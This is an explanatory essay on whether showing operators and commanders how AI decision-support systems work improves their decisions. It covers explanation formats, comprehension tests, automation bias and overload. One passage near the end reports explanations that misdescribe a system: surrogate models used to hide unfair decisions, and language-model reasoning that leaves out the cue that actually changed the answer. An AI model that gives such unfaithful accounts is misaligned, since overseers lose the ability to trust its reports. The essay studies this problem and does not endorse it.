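# Does technical transparency help non-expert decision-makers? What happens when operators and commanders are shown how an AI system works

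## What is shown, to whom, and what would count as help

Technical transparency means showing people how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works internally, including its algorithm, its training data, the weight it gives to each input, and the steps it takes to reach an answer. Armed forces, regulators and designers often ask for it because they believe people make better decisions when they can see how a system works. Most of these decision-makers are non-experts only in the sense that they have no training in building AI systems, and they may be very good pilots or physicians. Some are operators, who work at the screen and accept, reject or correct each output. Others are commanders, who are responsible for decisions based on those outputs and may know of them only through their staff. The software is typically a decision support system, which recommends or ranks options and leaves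 the decision to a person.

In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a four-year programme called Explainable AI. Its starting point was that the most accurate machine-learning systems, deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to explain, while a decision tree, whose branches anyone can follow, usually predicts less well. DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes explainable AI as "essential" if soldiers are to understand, trust and manage their machine partners. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe two intended users: an intelligence analyst who must know why the software picked out some activity for investigation, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and must understand how it makes decisions to use it properly on later missions. The programme's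 premise is that people must understand how a system works to use it well.

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports an apparent consensus behind that premise. A page later, it warns that the interfaces with the most detail about a system's inner workings are "not necessarily the most user-friendly or conducive to optimal operator performance". It cites no experiment for this, so the claim is a plausible hypothesis.

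Strictly, both claims could be true. Understanding might be necessary, and a crowded screen might be a poor way to produce it. Gunning and Aha themselves observe that early rule-based systems could print a trace of every inference, and that a summary of the inner workings still did not amount to a sufficient explanation. What experiments can test is the series of steps that would have to connect disclosure with a better decision. The person has to understand what the screen shows, find time to read it, use it to tell good advice from bad, and come to trust the system about as much as it deserves. (Disclosure may also serve auditors and courts, but that is a separate good.)

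### What designers can disclose

"Transparency" covers very different kinds of information, and an experiment on one kind is weak evidence about another. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments with human participants, separates information about a single prediction from information about the model and its data. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) adopts this scheme. It lists the model's uncertainty and the importance of each input to the case as information about a prediction, and overall performance, documentation and training data as information about the model. The table applies the division to an invented system that classifies radar tracks as missiles or aircraft.

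| Kind of disclosure | What the operator might see | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Source code or model structure | The program, or a diagram of the network's layers | The system |
| Feature weights | Speed counts for more than altitude across all tracks | The system |
| Training data | 40,000 recorded tracks, few of them of friendly jets | The system |
| Reasons for one output | Steep descent and no transponder reply | This track |
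| Confidence | A 70% probability that this track is a missile | This track |
| Track record | Three false alarms among the last 50 in this sector | The system's results |

The rows can overlap in practice. For example, designers can compute feature weights for a single case, and the weights then serve as reasons for that output. People can use confidence and track record without knowing how the system works, as most people use a weather forecast. So if operators do better when shown a reliability figure, that doesn't support showing them the algorithm.

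The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report written with military operations in mind, divides the field by time instead. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the AI system is doing. It supports situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Explainability provides the logic, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation after the fact. For example, a drone controller's screen that reads "rerouting north, fuel for 40 minutes" offers display transparency, while an account of why the planning software preferred north to south is an explanation. The two overlap, since many real-time displays include a short reason for the current plan, and researchers grade such displays into levels by how much they add to the basic status.

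The committee thinks that in fast military situations people will decide mainly from the display. Explanations will help later, by improving the operator's mental model, the working picture of how the system behaves that the operator brings to the next mission. When operators have enough time to read and digest an explanation, both the display and the explanation may directly affect the decision. This is more a judgement about attention than a finding, but it implies that good results from a display of current actions and plans do not show that a printout of the system's reasoning would help, let alone a description of the model's structure. The committee also found that transparency studies differ widely in the information they present, so a verdict on "transparency" in general, favourable or not, does not mean very much.

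### Ignorance of AI and ignorance of the task

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) divides expertise into knowledge of machine learning, of the domain the data describe, and of the setting in which people use the system. A physician may have plenty of the last two and none of the first, while the reverse may be true of a machine-learning engineer visiting a hospital.

The division matters because people can judge a piece of advice in two ways. They can reason from how the system works, for example by doubting an answer because the network was trained on few cases of that type, which takes some knowledge of machine learning. Or they can check the advice, or the reason given for it, against what they know of the task. A radiologist who learns that a diagnosis rested on a shadow at the edge of the image can examine the shadow, but lacks the knowledge to use a diagram of the network's layers.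 Somebody recruited online to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend may lack both kinds of knowledge, and so can do little with either kind of explanation.

Studies in this literature commonly recruit participants online, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about commanders. Lai and colleagues found that although many of the decision tasks in their survey call for domain expertise, the participants are seldom experts, and they consider it unclear whether results from crowdworkers would hold for judges or doctors. Researchers often choose a task because a dataset is available, which is why so many studies concern reoffending. On some tasks, participants have little relevant knowledge. People trying to pick out fake hotel reviews without help, for instance, perform close to chance, so they are poorly placed to test the reason an AI gives for its answer. If disclosure fails to help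 in such a study, the cause may be the participants' ignorance of the task. We therefore can't safely infer that an experienced officer would fail in the same way, or assume that experience would prevent the failure. Lai and colleagues also caution that findings about reliance in low-risk tasks may not extend to high-risk ones.

### What studies measure

DARPA's evaluation plan, as Gunning and Aha describe it, compared users who received explanations with users who received partial ones or none, and with users of a standard system that could not produce explanations. Its measures of success included user satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental model, task performance and appropriate trust. Other experimenters add response time, situation awareness and workload. Workload is the mental effort a task demands, and they measure it with a questionnaire, a second task or physiological signs.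 Task performance most often means accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct.

The literature often conflates trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its output. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do. For example, an operator with ten seconds left to decide may follow a system he distrusts.

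These measures can move in opposite directions. The National Academies committee cites a 2019 experiment by Kunze and colleagues in which information about a system's uncertainty improved trust and people's performance when they took over control from the system, but also increased their workload. In a 1990 study by Selcon, people took longer to decide when the displayed confidence levels were high. Several other experiments found no increase in perceived workload from added transparency. The measures can diverge because reading takes time and effort whether or not the text is useful. People may also like a fluent explanation that doesn't help with the case at hand, or learn a good deal about a system without changing any decisions, because they were already deciding correctly. At some point, added information lowers performance because people can't process it in the time available, a problem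 known as information overload.

User satisfaction is not sufficient evidence that transparency helps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) asks evaluators to look at objective performance and recovery from errors as well as ratings of confidence and trust. The goal is calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, rather than more trust. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the corresponding failures as overreliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

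Automation bias is psychologists' name for the tendency to let a machine's cue replace one's own checking. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment in which an automated alert warned 25 pilots of an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal. All 25 shut the engine down. The pilots also missed 55% of other failures, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. One false alarm and 25 pilots are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the automation followed fixed rules, unlike a learning system. Still, having contrary evidence on the instrument panel, and the expertise to interpret it, did not prevent the pilots from following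 the false alert.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better. According to Konaev and colleagues, people tend to trust human forecasts over algorithmic ones even though algorithms are generally more accurate. People who start with high expectations of a system also lower their estimate of its reliability too far after seeing it make a mistake. A disclosure that makes a system look competent would help an averse user but harm a complacent one, and averaging results across both kinds of user will hide both effects.

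### How accuracy can rise while error-catching falls

For decisions with two options, such as hostile or friendly, the relation between reliance and accuracy is exact. A person can end up right in only two ways: by accepting right advice, or by overriding wrong advice, since rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. Schoeffer and colleagues build their analysis on this identity. Writing *a* for the AI's accuracy and P for a probability,

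accuracy = *a* × P(accept if AI right) + (1 − *a*) × P(override if AI wrong)

As an illustration, suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, so *a* = 0.8. An operator accepts 85% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, overriding the other 40%. Accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.76. The designers then add an explanation, and acceptance rises by ten percentage points, to 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. Accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, even though the operator now overrides only 30% of the AI's mistakes, down from 40%.

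The explanation has not made the operator better at telling good advice from bad. The gap between acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice was 25 points before the explanation and is 25 points after it. The operator just accepts more advice of both kinds. An equal increase *d* in both acceptance rates changes accuracy by (2*a* − 1) × *d*, which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. An order from headquarters to follow the AI more often could have had the same result.

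Whether the six-point gain is worth having depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does. Over 1,000 decisions, the operator with the explanation rejects right advice 40 times instead of 120, but accepts wrong advice 140 times instead of 120. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one, the explanation has made things worse. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this difference in harm, because it counts firing on a friendly aircraft and holding fire on a real missile as one error each. The gain also depends on the AI remaining accurate. If the enemy changed tactics and the AI's accuracy dropped to 40% while the operator's habits stayed the same, the operator would score 0.58 without the explanation and 0.56 with it.

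The overall rate at which people follow advice is no substitute for the separate probabilities of following right and wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and a person who follows it in 66.7% of cases. Final accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

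A person who "accepts" the AI's advice has not necessarily relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's initial decision already agreed with the AI. Some experimenters therefore have participants decide alone, see the advice, and decide again. This isolates the influence of the advice, but Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may cling to their first answer and that much real work includes no such independent decision. When participants see the case and the advice together, the formula still gives their accuracy correctly, but it cannot show how often the advice changed anyone's mind.

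The pattern in the illustration also appears in data. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people with ordinary experience of used cars judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right three times in four. Some participants saw only the overall recommendation. Others also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical specifications, with a written explanation for each verdict and for the recommendation. Participants' accuracy was 61.8% with the barest display and 66.9% with the fullest. With the fullest display, they accepted right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%).

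The fall in overrides is the less certain part of the result. A test across all four versions of the display found no reliable difference when the advice was wrong. But when Mishra and colleagues pooled the versions with and without explanations, revealing the separate verdicts reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, a difference that was just statistically significant. Even with the fullest display, participants scored well below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation.

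## Whether people without AI training can understand algorithms and data

Researchers test objectively whether people understand a disclosure by asking them to predict a model's output for a new case, say what would change an output, or recognise a question that can't be answered from the explanation. They also ask people to rate their own understanding, and these ratings often don't match the test scores.

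### One prediction in five formats

Suppose an army transport office uses a small model to estimate the chance that a truck will break down on its next trip. The model computes a score, *z*, from three facts about the truck:

*z* = −5 + 0.05 × (thousands of km since overhaul) + 0.6 × (repairs in the past year) + 0.1 × (°C by which the oil runs hot)

The model converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and flags every truck at 50% or above, which is any truck with a score of zero or more. A truck with 40,000 km since its overhaul, four repairs and oil running 10 °C hot scores −5 + 2 + 2.4 + 1 = 0.4, a probability of 60%, so the model flags it. The average truck in the fleet (30,000 km, two repairs, 5 °C) scores −1.8, a probability of 14%. The table shows what a transport officer might see.

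| Format | What the officer sees | What the officer must work out | A typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight table | Distance 0.05, repairs 0.6, oil temperature 0.1 | How each weight combines with its unit and this truck's figures | Distance hardly matters |
| Feature-importance chart | Bars comparing this truck with the average one: repairs 1.2, distance 0.5, oil temperature 0.5 | That the bars concern one truck and depend on the comparison | Repairs matter most for every truck |
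| Rule | Flag if at least 4 repairs, 10 °C hot and 32,000 km | That the model also flags trucks outside the rule | A truck outside the rule is safe |
| Counterfactual | With oil only 5 °C hot, this truck would have had no flag | That other changes would also have removed the flag | Oil temperature matters most |
| Training-data summary | 9,000 summer trips by 300 trucks, 94% on paved roads | How well the model does on other kinds of trip | The model is useless on gravel |

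Everything the officer sees in the table is accurate. Distance has the smallest weight only because it is measured in thousands of kilometres. If it were measured in tens of thousands, the weight would be 0.5 and every prediction would stay the same. A truck with no repairs, 80,000 km and oil 12 °C too hot scores 0.2 and gets a flag, although the rule doesn't cover it. One fewer repair would also have removed the first truck's flag, as cooler oil would.

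A more dangerous mistake is to read a weight as a cause. The model has learned that trucks with many repairs break down more often, probably because they are in poor condition. An officer who cancelled repairs to lower the scores would get lower scores and more breakdowns. A mechanic would immediately see that cancelling repairs is absurd, but only from knowing trucks, because nothing in the weight table rules it out. The mechanic might be less sure about hot oil, which can cause engine wear or be a symptom of a failing pump.

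Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, describe a related mistake. A person sees that a factor counted against an application and concludes that raising it would improve the result, but the chart shows only how much the factor contributed at its current value. Even a correct reading may be incomplete. A participant quoted in *Trust in Transparency* (2025) understood that income had more weight than sex in a model's decision but was "not sure how much the weight is".

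### What objective tests have found

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about a model that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half were given a weighted sum, like the truck model, and the rest a decision tree. The researchers chose these simple models so that every explanation would be accurate and any mistake would come from how participants read it.

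Each participant saw explanations in four formats. One was the model itself, shown as an equation with its weights or as a drawing of the tree. The others were a chart of each feature's overall importance, a counterfactual, and a decision surface, which maps how the prediction for one person changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed. For each format, participants marked two statements as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer".

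| Format | Correct about what it showed | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The paper's text gives the first column and the 39%; its regression coefficients imply the approximate figures.)

People who saw the whole model, the most technical transparency possible, did better than the 33% expected from random guessing. But half of them still got the statement wrong, even though each model fit on one line or in one small diagram. Participants who saw the decision tree did no better on the displayed facts than those who saw the equation, although decision trees have a reputation for being readable by anyone.

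Scores in the second column are lower, and the two formats that people read best have the lowest scores there. Participants who got more of the displayed facts right were no better at noticing what was missing. For the feature-importance chart, the open statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Readers can't tell from the chart whether this is true, because its bars show the size of each feature's influence but not its direction.

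I trust the general pattern of lower scores on the open statements for every format, but I would not take these figures as the rate at which people misread such charts. A participant who answered "true" may have relied on the sensible belief that a high BMI goes with diabetes, instead of on the chart. People taking a test also expect its questions to have answers. Each participant saw only one open statement per format, and some of the statements may have been harder than others.

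In other experiments, showing people how a model works helped them understand it. Cheng and colleagues (2019) gave non-experts different explanations of a university admissions algorithm, then tested whether they could identify each factor's influence and predict the output when an applicant's details changed. According to Xuan and colleagues' summary, people understood the algorithm better when they could see its internal workings, and also when they could interact with the explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, cites a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which explaining the whole prediction process helped 17 non-experts understand a recommendation system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could better simulate the predictions of a clear, small model. So lay people can learn how a simple algorithm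 works if the display is good and they have time. These studies don't show that lay people could learn anything useful from the weights of a large neural network, which nobody can work through by hand.

People may find it easier to understand an explanation of one case (a local explanation) than one of the model's overall behaviour (a global explanation). Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, report that physicians in a 2021 study by Wanner and colleagues achieved 55% "performance" with global explanations and 81–87% with local ones, which also took much less mental effort. Margondai and Mouloua don't say what the percentages measure, so the size of the gap means little. In the disease-risk experiment, participants scored 85% and 53% on displayed facts with the local formats and 68% and 50% with the global ones, which suggests that the format matters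 at least as much as whether the explanation is local or global.

Ordinary developers may take less care over their explanations than researchers, who design and pilot theirs. In the experiment reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations of a medical model for patients and nurses, and the researchers judged 88% of the solutions likely to be inscrutable without machine-learning expertise. Many used terms such as "confusion matrix" or "kappa" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", which a nurse would have known. Only 7% of the explanations of individual predictions and 12% of the global ones were technically wrong or wholly inscrutable. These figures are the researchers' judgements, not test scores from patients or nurses. Still, a rule that only requires an explanation could easily produce a correct one that its readers can't use.

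### Feeling that one understands

Most people believe they know how a zip or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002) in which people's confidence fell sharply when they had to give an explanation. Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who had read explanations of an AI model. According to the summary in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), their participants felt that they understood the model but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.

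Each explanation in that study covered a single prediction, but people drew conclusions from them about the whole model. The transport officer could do the same after seeing three flagged trucks for which repairs had the longest bar. He would feel he had learned that the model works by flagging trucks with many repairs, and would wrongly predict that it would not flag a truck without any.

In the disease-risk experiment, Xuan and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 72 for statements that the explanations settled and 67 for those they left open. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On the open statements, the pattern reversed, and people who made up an answer were more confident than those who recognized that there was none. This reversal was statistically significant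 for the feature-importance chart and for the model itself, but not for the other two formats. A staff officer's confidence that he has understood the chart is therefore weak evidence that he knows its limits.

The illusion may be worse among novices. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites one in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. But people can also underrate their understanding. When Cheng and colleagues showed participants the admissions algorithm's internal workings, the participants scored higher on a test but didn't feel they understood the algorithm any better, possibly because there was so much to take in.

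Xuan and colleagues' 2026 study began with nine interviews about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants mostly read the displayed information correctly, but when asked for information that wasn't there, they often made up an assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from it. For example, one display was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change as a single feature varied, and participants took the curve's appearance as evidence of how important that feature was. The researchers call such explanations "leaky" because reading them properly depends on details that the display hides for simplicity.

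The researchers gave participants a dashboard with several other explanations, and then a chatbot that chose a suitable one for each question, but neither reliably corrected the mistake. This fits an observation in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA's programme, that learners protect an oversimplified belief with supporting arguments, which psychologists call knowledge shields.

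Stating an explanation's limits did help. The researchers built a second chatbot that tells the user that the current explanation can't support the conclusion, and why, before giving an explanation that answers the question. In an online experiment with 316 participants, it significantly improved people's recognition of what an explanation left unanswered, for both types of explanation tested. For the transport officer, this might be one sentence under the chart: "These bars compare this truck with the average truck and do not show what would prevent a breakdown."

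### What people conclude from training data

A description of the training data might be easier for people to use than a description of the algorithm, because most people know from ordinary life that a small or lopsided sample is a poor guide. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested this with 27 participants: nine with some training in machine learning, eight from computing or engineering without such training, and ten from other backgrounds. Participants read about four imagined systems, which recommended bail decisions, recognised facial expressions, assessed university applications and identified speakers by voice. For each system, a page of questions and answers covered how the data were collected, whom they described, the recommended uses and the known problems.

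The pages for the bail and facial-expression systems contained warning signs, such as small samples and unequal numbers of men and women. Participants noticed these and rated the two systems lower. Median trust was 26.5 for the systems with warning signs and 31 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42, and median fairness was 17.5 against 22.5, on a scale from 4 to 28. Ratings didn't differ significantly with expertise, though with only eight to ten people in each group, the study could have missed a fair-sized difference. Four of the nine trained participants thought the pages would be more useful to people like themselves, but none of the untrained participants complained that the material was too technical.

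This is good evidence that non-experts react sensibly to an obvious defect in the data. But the study had no objective test of understanding and no comparison group that didn't see the page, so it is poor evidence that participants understood how the defect would affect the system. Six participants said they couldn't judge the system's fairness from the data alone. Three of them, all trained in machine learning, wanted to know which factors went into the decision, while the other three couldn't say what was missing.

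Another participant with machine-learning training reasoned that because most applicants in the admissions data were from Canada, the model would be biased towards Canadian students. That is a good reason to investigate, but the data summary can't show that the model is biased. A group that makes up one per cent of a million records still has 10,000, which may be plenty to learn from, and equal numbers of each group won't prevent bias if the records reflect the prejudices of past admissions officers. Somebody has to measure the system's errors separately for each group, and likewise for trucks on gravel roads.

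*Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 39 people criticised an automated hiring system after reading about its data either as a narrative or as questions and answers. The format affected how accurate their criticisms were. A web summary of the study, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, adds that people who read the questions and answers made more specific criticisms but looked up only what they already suspected, and so missed other problems. A commander's staff who can query a system's documentation would run the same risk.

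In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) compared summaries of training data with detailed descriptions. The 32 participants preferred the detailed descriptions, which raised their trust and perceived understanding, and Anik and Bunt conclude in the abstract that transparency comes from "embracing" detail. They are more cautious in a second paper on the same experiment, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026). They had tried to measure actual understanding by checking the accuracy of participants' criticisms, and found this hard to score because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. Participants also skipped parts of the detailed descriptions. The reported gain in understanding may therefore be partly an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand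 something. The second paper seems to me the better guide to the result.

Descriptions of training data are more clearly useful when the reader can change the data. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (2023) reports experiments in which people adjusted the training data of a healthcare prediction model to make it more accurate. Those who saw explanations of the data improved the model more than those who saw explanations of the model itself, and those who saw both did best. An officer who receives a finished system can't remove bad records, though he can refuse to use the system for trips unlike those in the data.

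All of this assumes that the description contains some information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) collects real vendors' answers to questions about the training data of their AI products for the public sector. One vendor of software for detecting objects in city streets answered that its datasets "were collected with proprietary methods" and exceeded industry standards. This answer received the lowest mark on a three-point scale, and even an expert could not tell from it whether the sample was lopsided.

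### Whether training in AI solves the problem

Data scientists can misread explanations too, so ignorance of machine learning isn't the only problem. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, which produce feature-importance charts and similar displays, according to a review by Xuan and colleagues. The review also cites a study by Collaris and colleagues in which practitioners' expectations of feature-importance charts for single cases didn't consistently match the assumptions behind the methods.

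The truck example shows how a competent programmer could misread the chart. Repairs had the longest bar, 1.2 against 0.5 for distance, because the chart compared the flagged truck with the average one. Suppose the tool instead compares it with a truck fresh from overhaul, with the same two repairs and oil 5 °C hot. The bar for distance grows to 0.05 × 40 = 2.0, and distance becomes the main reason for the flag, although the model and the flagged truck haven't changed. Someone who knows how to train such a model may still not know which comparison the tool makes by default.

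Training does help somewhat. The 2024 survey found that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do, and the 2025 survey of explainable AI reports that only machine-learning experts benefited from explanations of how a model learned. But an officer who has taken a short course on AI will know much less than the data scientists in Kaur's study. It would probably be more useful to teach officers the two or three mistakes they are most likely to make when reading their own system's display, since a warning of that kind worked for the participants in the chatbot experiment.

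### Explanations that misdescribe the system

A person can fully understand an explanation and still form a false belief about the system because the explanation is wrong. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which seem convincing to users, and faithful ones, which reflect the model's internal reasoning. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the dangerous ones, because nothing in the text or chart shows that they are unfaithful.

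A faithful explanation of the truck model is easy to give because the model consists of its weights. For a large neural network, designers often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the network has been trained. In one common method, the software makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs each through the network and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to those outputs and shows the user that model's weights, so the explanation describes the simple model rather than the network itself.

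The stand-in may be a bad copy, or it may give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Suppose old trucks nearly always have many repairs, and the network relies on age. A stand-in that relies on repairs will agree with the network on almost every truck. An officer who studies the explanation will expect the network to flag a new truck with many repairs, but it won't. Designers can exploit this gap. Xuan and colleagues cite work in which researchers hid a model's unfair decisions by deriving the explanations from a fair-looking stand-in. Xuan's team used only transparent models in their own experiment, so its scores don't include the further mistakes that an unfaithful explanation would cause.

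Language models raise the problem in a new form, because many of them can write out reasoning steps before an answer. The model generates these steps word by word, like any other text. They resemble the printed traces of early rule-based systems but, unlike those traces, don't record the system's internal calculations. The written reasoning may influence the answer and still omit something that determined it.

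Researchers can test for such omissions without seeing inside the model. They might ask a planning assistant to choose between two routes, then ask again with a note added that the colonel prefers the northern one. If the assistant switches to the northern route but cites only fuel and bridges in its reasoning, it has left out the note that changed its answer. An officer who sees only the second reply can't detect the omission, however well he knows fuel and bridges, because every step in the reasoning may be true.

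*Irresponsible Counselors* argues that fluent, orderly and confident text makes people feel that a matter is settled, so they are less likely to check it elsewhere. It infers this from the illusion of explanatory depth and does not test it experimentally. *The Illusion of Competence* offers some experimental support. Participants judged what a system that answers questions about images could do, with and without explanations in ordinary language, and in some cases the researchers had altered the system's input. Participants had difficulty using the explanations to work out the system's limitations, even though the researchers had chosen a simple case.

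## How extra detail overloads attention

A transport officer who reads a feature-importance chart correctly at his desk may have no use for it with six trucks waiting at the gate. Reading it takes time and attention away from the rest of his job, including looking at the trucks.

### How a person comes to skip a check

People use working memory to hold facts while they reason with them. Psychologists often put its limit at about four items, an estimate published by Nelson Cowan in 2001 and adopted by Margondai and Mouloua. An operator judging a radar track may already have its speed, its heading and the last radio call in mind. If he then reads three feature weights, he will probably forget one of those facts, perhaps without noticing. People can remember a familiar pattern as a single item, so an experienced operator remembers "diving towards the ship" while a novice remembers speed, height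 and heading separately. But experience with radar does not teach an operator to group feature weights in this way.

Extra detail also makes each fact slower to find. Search time grows with the number of items on the display that resemble the one the operator wants, and a column of weights looks much like any other column of numbers. Reading about the model also takes his attention off the radar picture. When he returns, he has to rebuild his understanding of the situation, which may have changed in the meantime.

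Under time pressure, people first speed up and then skip steps. They often skip checking the AI's advice, because when the advice is usually right, skipping the check usually does no harm. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people save effort in this way even without a deadline. They argue that people form a general opinion of the AI's competence and use it to decide whether to follow the advice, because weighing each explanation on its merits takes effort.

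Added information can also save effort, for instance by shortening the search. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment with 213 people using Bayesian optimisation, a method that chooses which settings to try next. Participants rated the work as less mentally demanding when they had an explanation, whichever of three formats it came in. Clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) also reported a lower workload with the AI system than without it. But the senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticising its output, and some of them objected to the density of the display.

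### A ten-minute budget

Suppose software sends an operator twelve recommendations in ten minutes, one every 50 seconds. For each one, he takes 8 seconds to read the stated reason, 30 to check the source data (such as the radar picture), and 20 to read the model's weights. That adds up to 58 seconds, 8 more than he has, before he spends any time on the decision. He falls 8 seconds further behind with each recommendation and finishes checking the twelfth 96 seconds after the ten minutes are up. If that delay is too long, he has to drop a check.

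| What the operator reads each time | Seconds each | Total for twelve | Against 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, source data and weights | 58 | 696 | 96 over |
| Source data and weights | 50 | 600 | Nothing to spare |
| Reason and source data | 38 | 456 | 144 to spare |
| Reason and weights | 28 | 336 | 264 to spare |

Operators may be most tempted to skip the source data, because that saves the most time and the reason and the weights are probably side by side in the AI system's own window. But only the source data come from outside the AI system. If the software has mistaken a friendly jet's shallow turn for a steep descent, the stated reason will be "steep descent" and the weights will show that steep descents count heavily towards "missile", so the operator will find the mistake only by looking at the track.

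He should drop the weights, because they are the same for all twelve recommendations and he learns nothing new from them after the first reading. He could read them once at the start and have 124 seconds left, or study them before the shift and have the full 144. The reason is worth the 8 seconds because it shows him which part of the source data matters, and without it the 30-second check would probably take longer.

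Even the shorter routine leaves only 12 seconds for each decision, and real recommendations don't arrive at even intervals. If three come at once, the third waits 76 seconds. These durations are invented, but their order of magnitude is realistic. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, timed medical students classifying chest X-rays and found that they averaged between 35 and 73 seconds per image, depending on the explanation.

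### The inverted U

Writers on information overload usually describe it with a curve shaped like an upside-down U. People decide badly with too little information and better with more, but past some point each further fact crowds out a more useful one. The psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed a curve of this kind in 1967, relating the complexity of a person's surroundings to how well the person thinks.

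Consumer researchers soon tested the idea by giving shoppers more facts about more brands. In 1974 Jacoby, Speller and Kohn reported that shoppers with the most information chose worse. Russo reanalysed their results the same year and concluded that more information had helped. One difficulty was that a shopper with more brands to choose from is less likely to pick the best one by chance, which looks like overload even if nobody is overloaded.

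The curve is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify where the peak lies. A researcher can place an experiment to the left of the peak if extra detail helped and to the right if it harmed. A fair test needs to compare at least three amounts of the same kind of information, as the RoboLeader experiments did with people supervising a robot convoy. Preferably, the researchers would also predict the peak in advance.

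Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came fairly close to such a design. They had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images in five stages. The clinicians first worked alone, then received the AI's diagnosis. The later stages added, in turn, the AI's probabilities, the suspected location of the tumour, and the system's confidence in different parts of that location. Some of the additions raised stress. Every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness could have raised the stress and practice could have hidden other harmful effects. Each stage also added a different kind of information, so the stress can't be attributed to the amount of information alone.

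Reviewers have found little other evidence. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites one study in which an explanation's size affected mental load and another in which its structure did, but reports weaker links between load and other outcomes than expected. The inverted U is a reasonable guess about what must happen eventually, since nobody can read a thousand weights in 50 seconds, but there is little evidence for using it to judge whether a given display has passed the peak.

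### Apartment prices with a visible model

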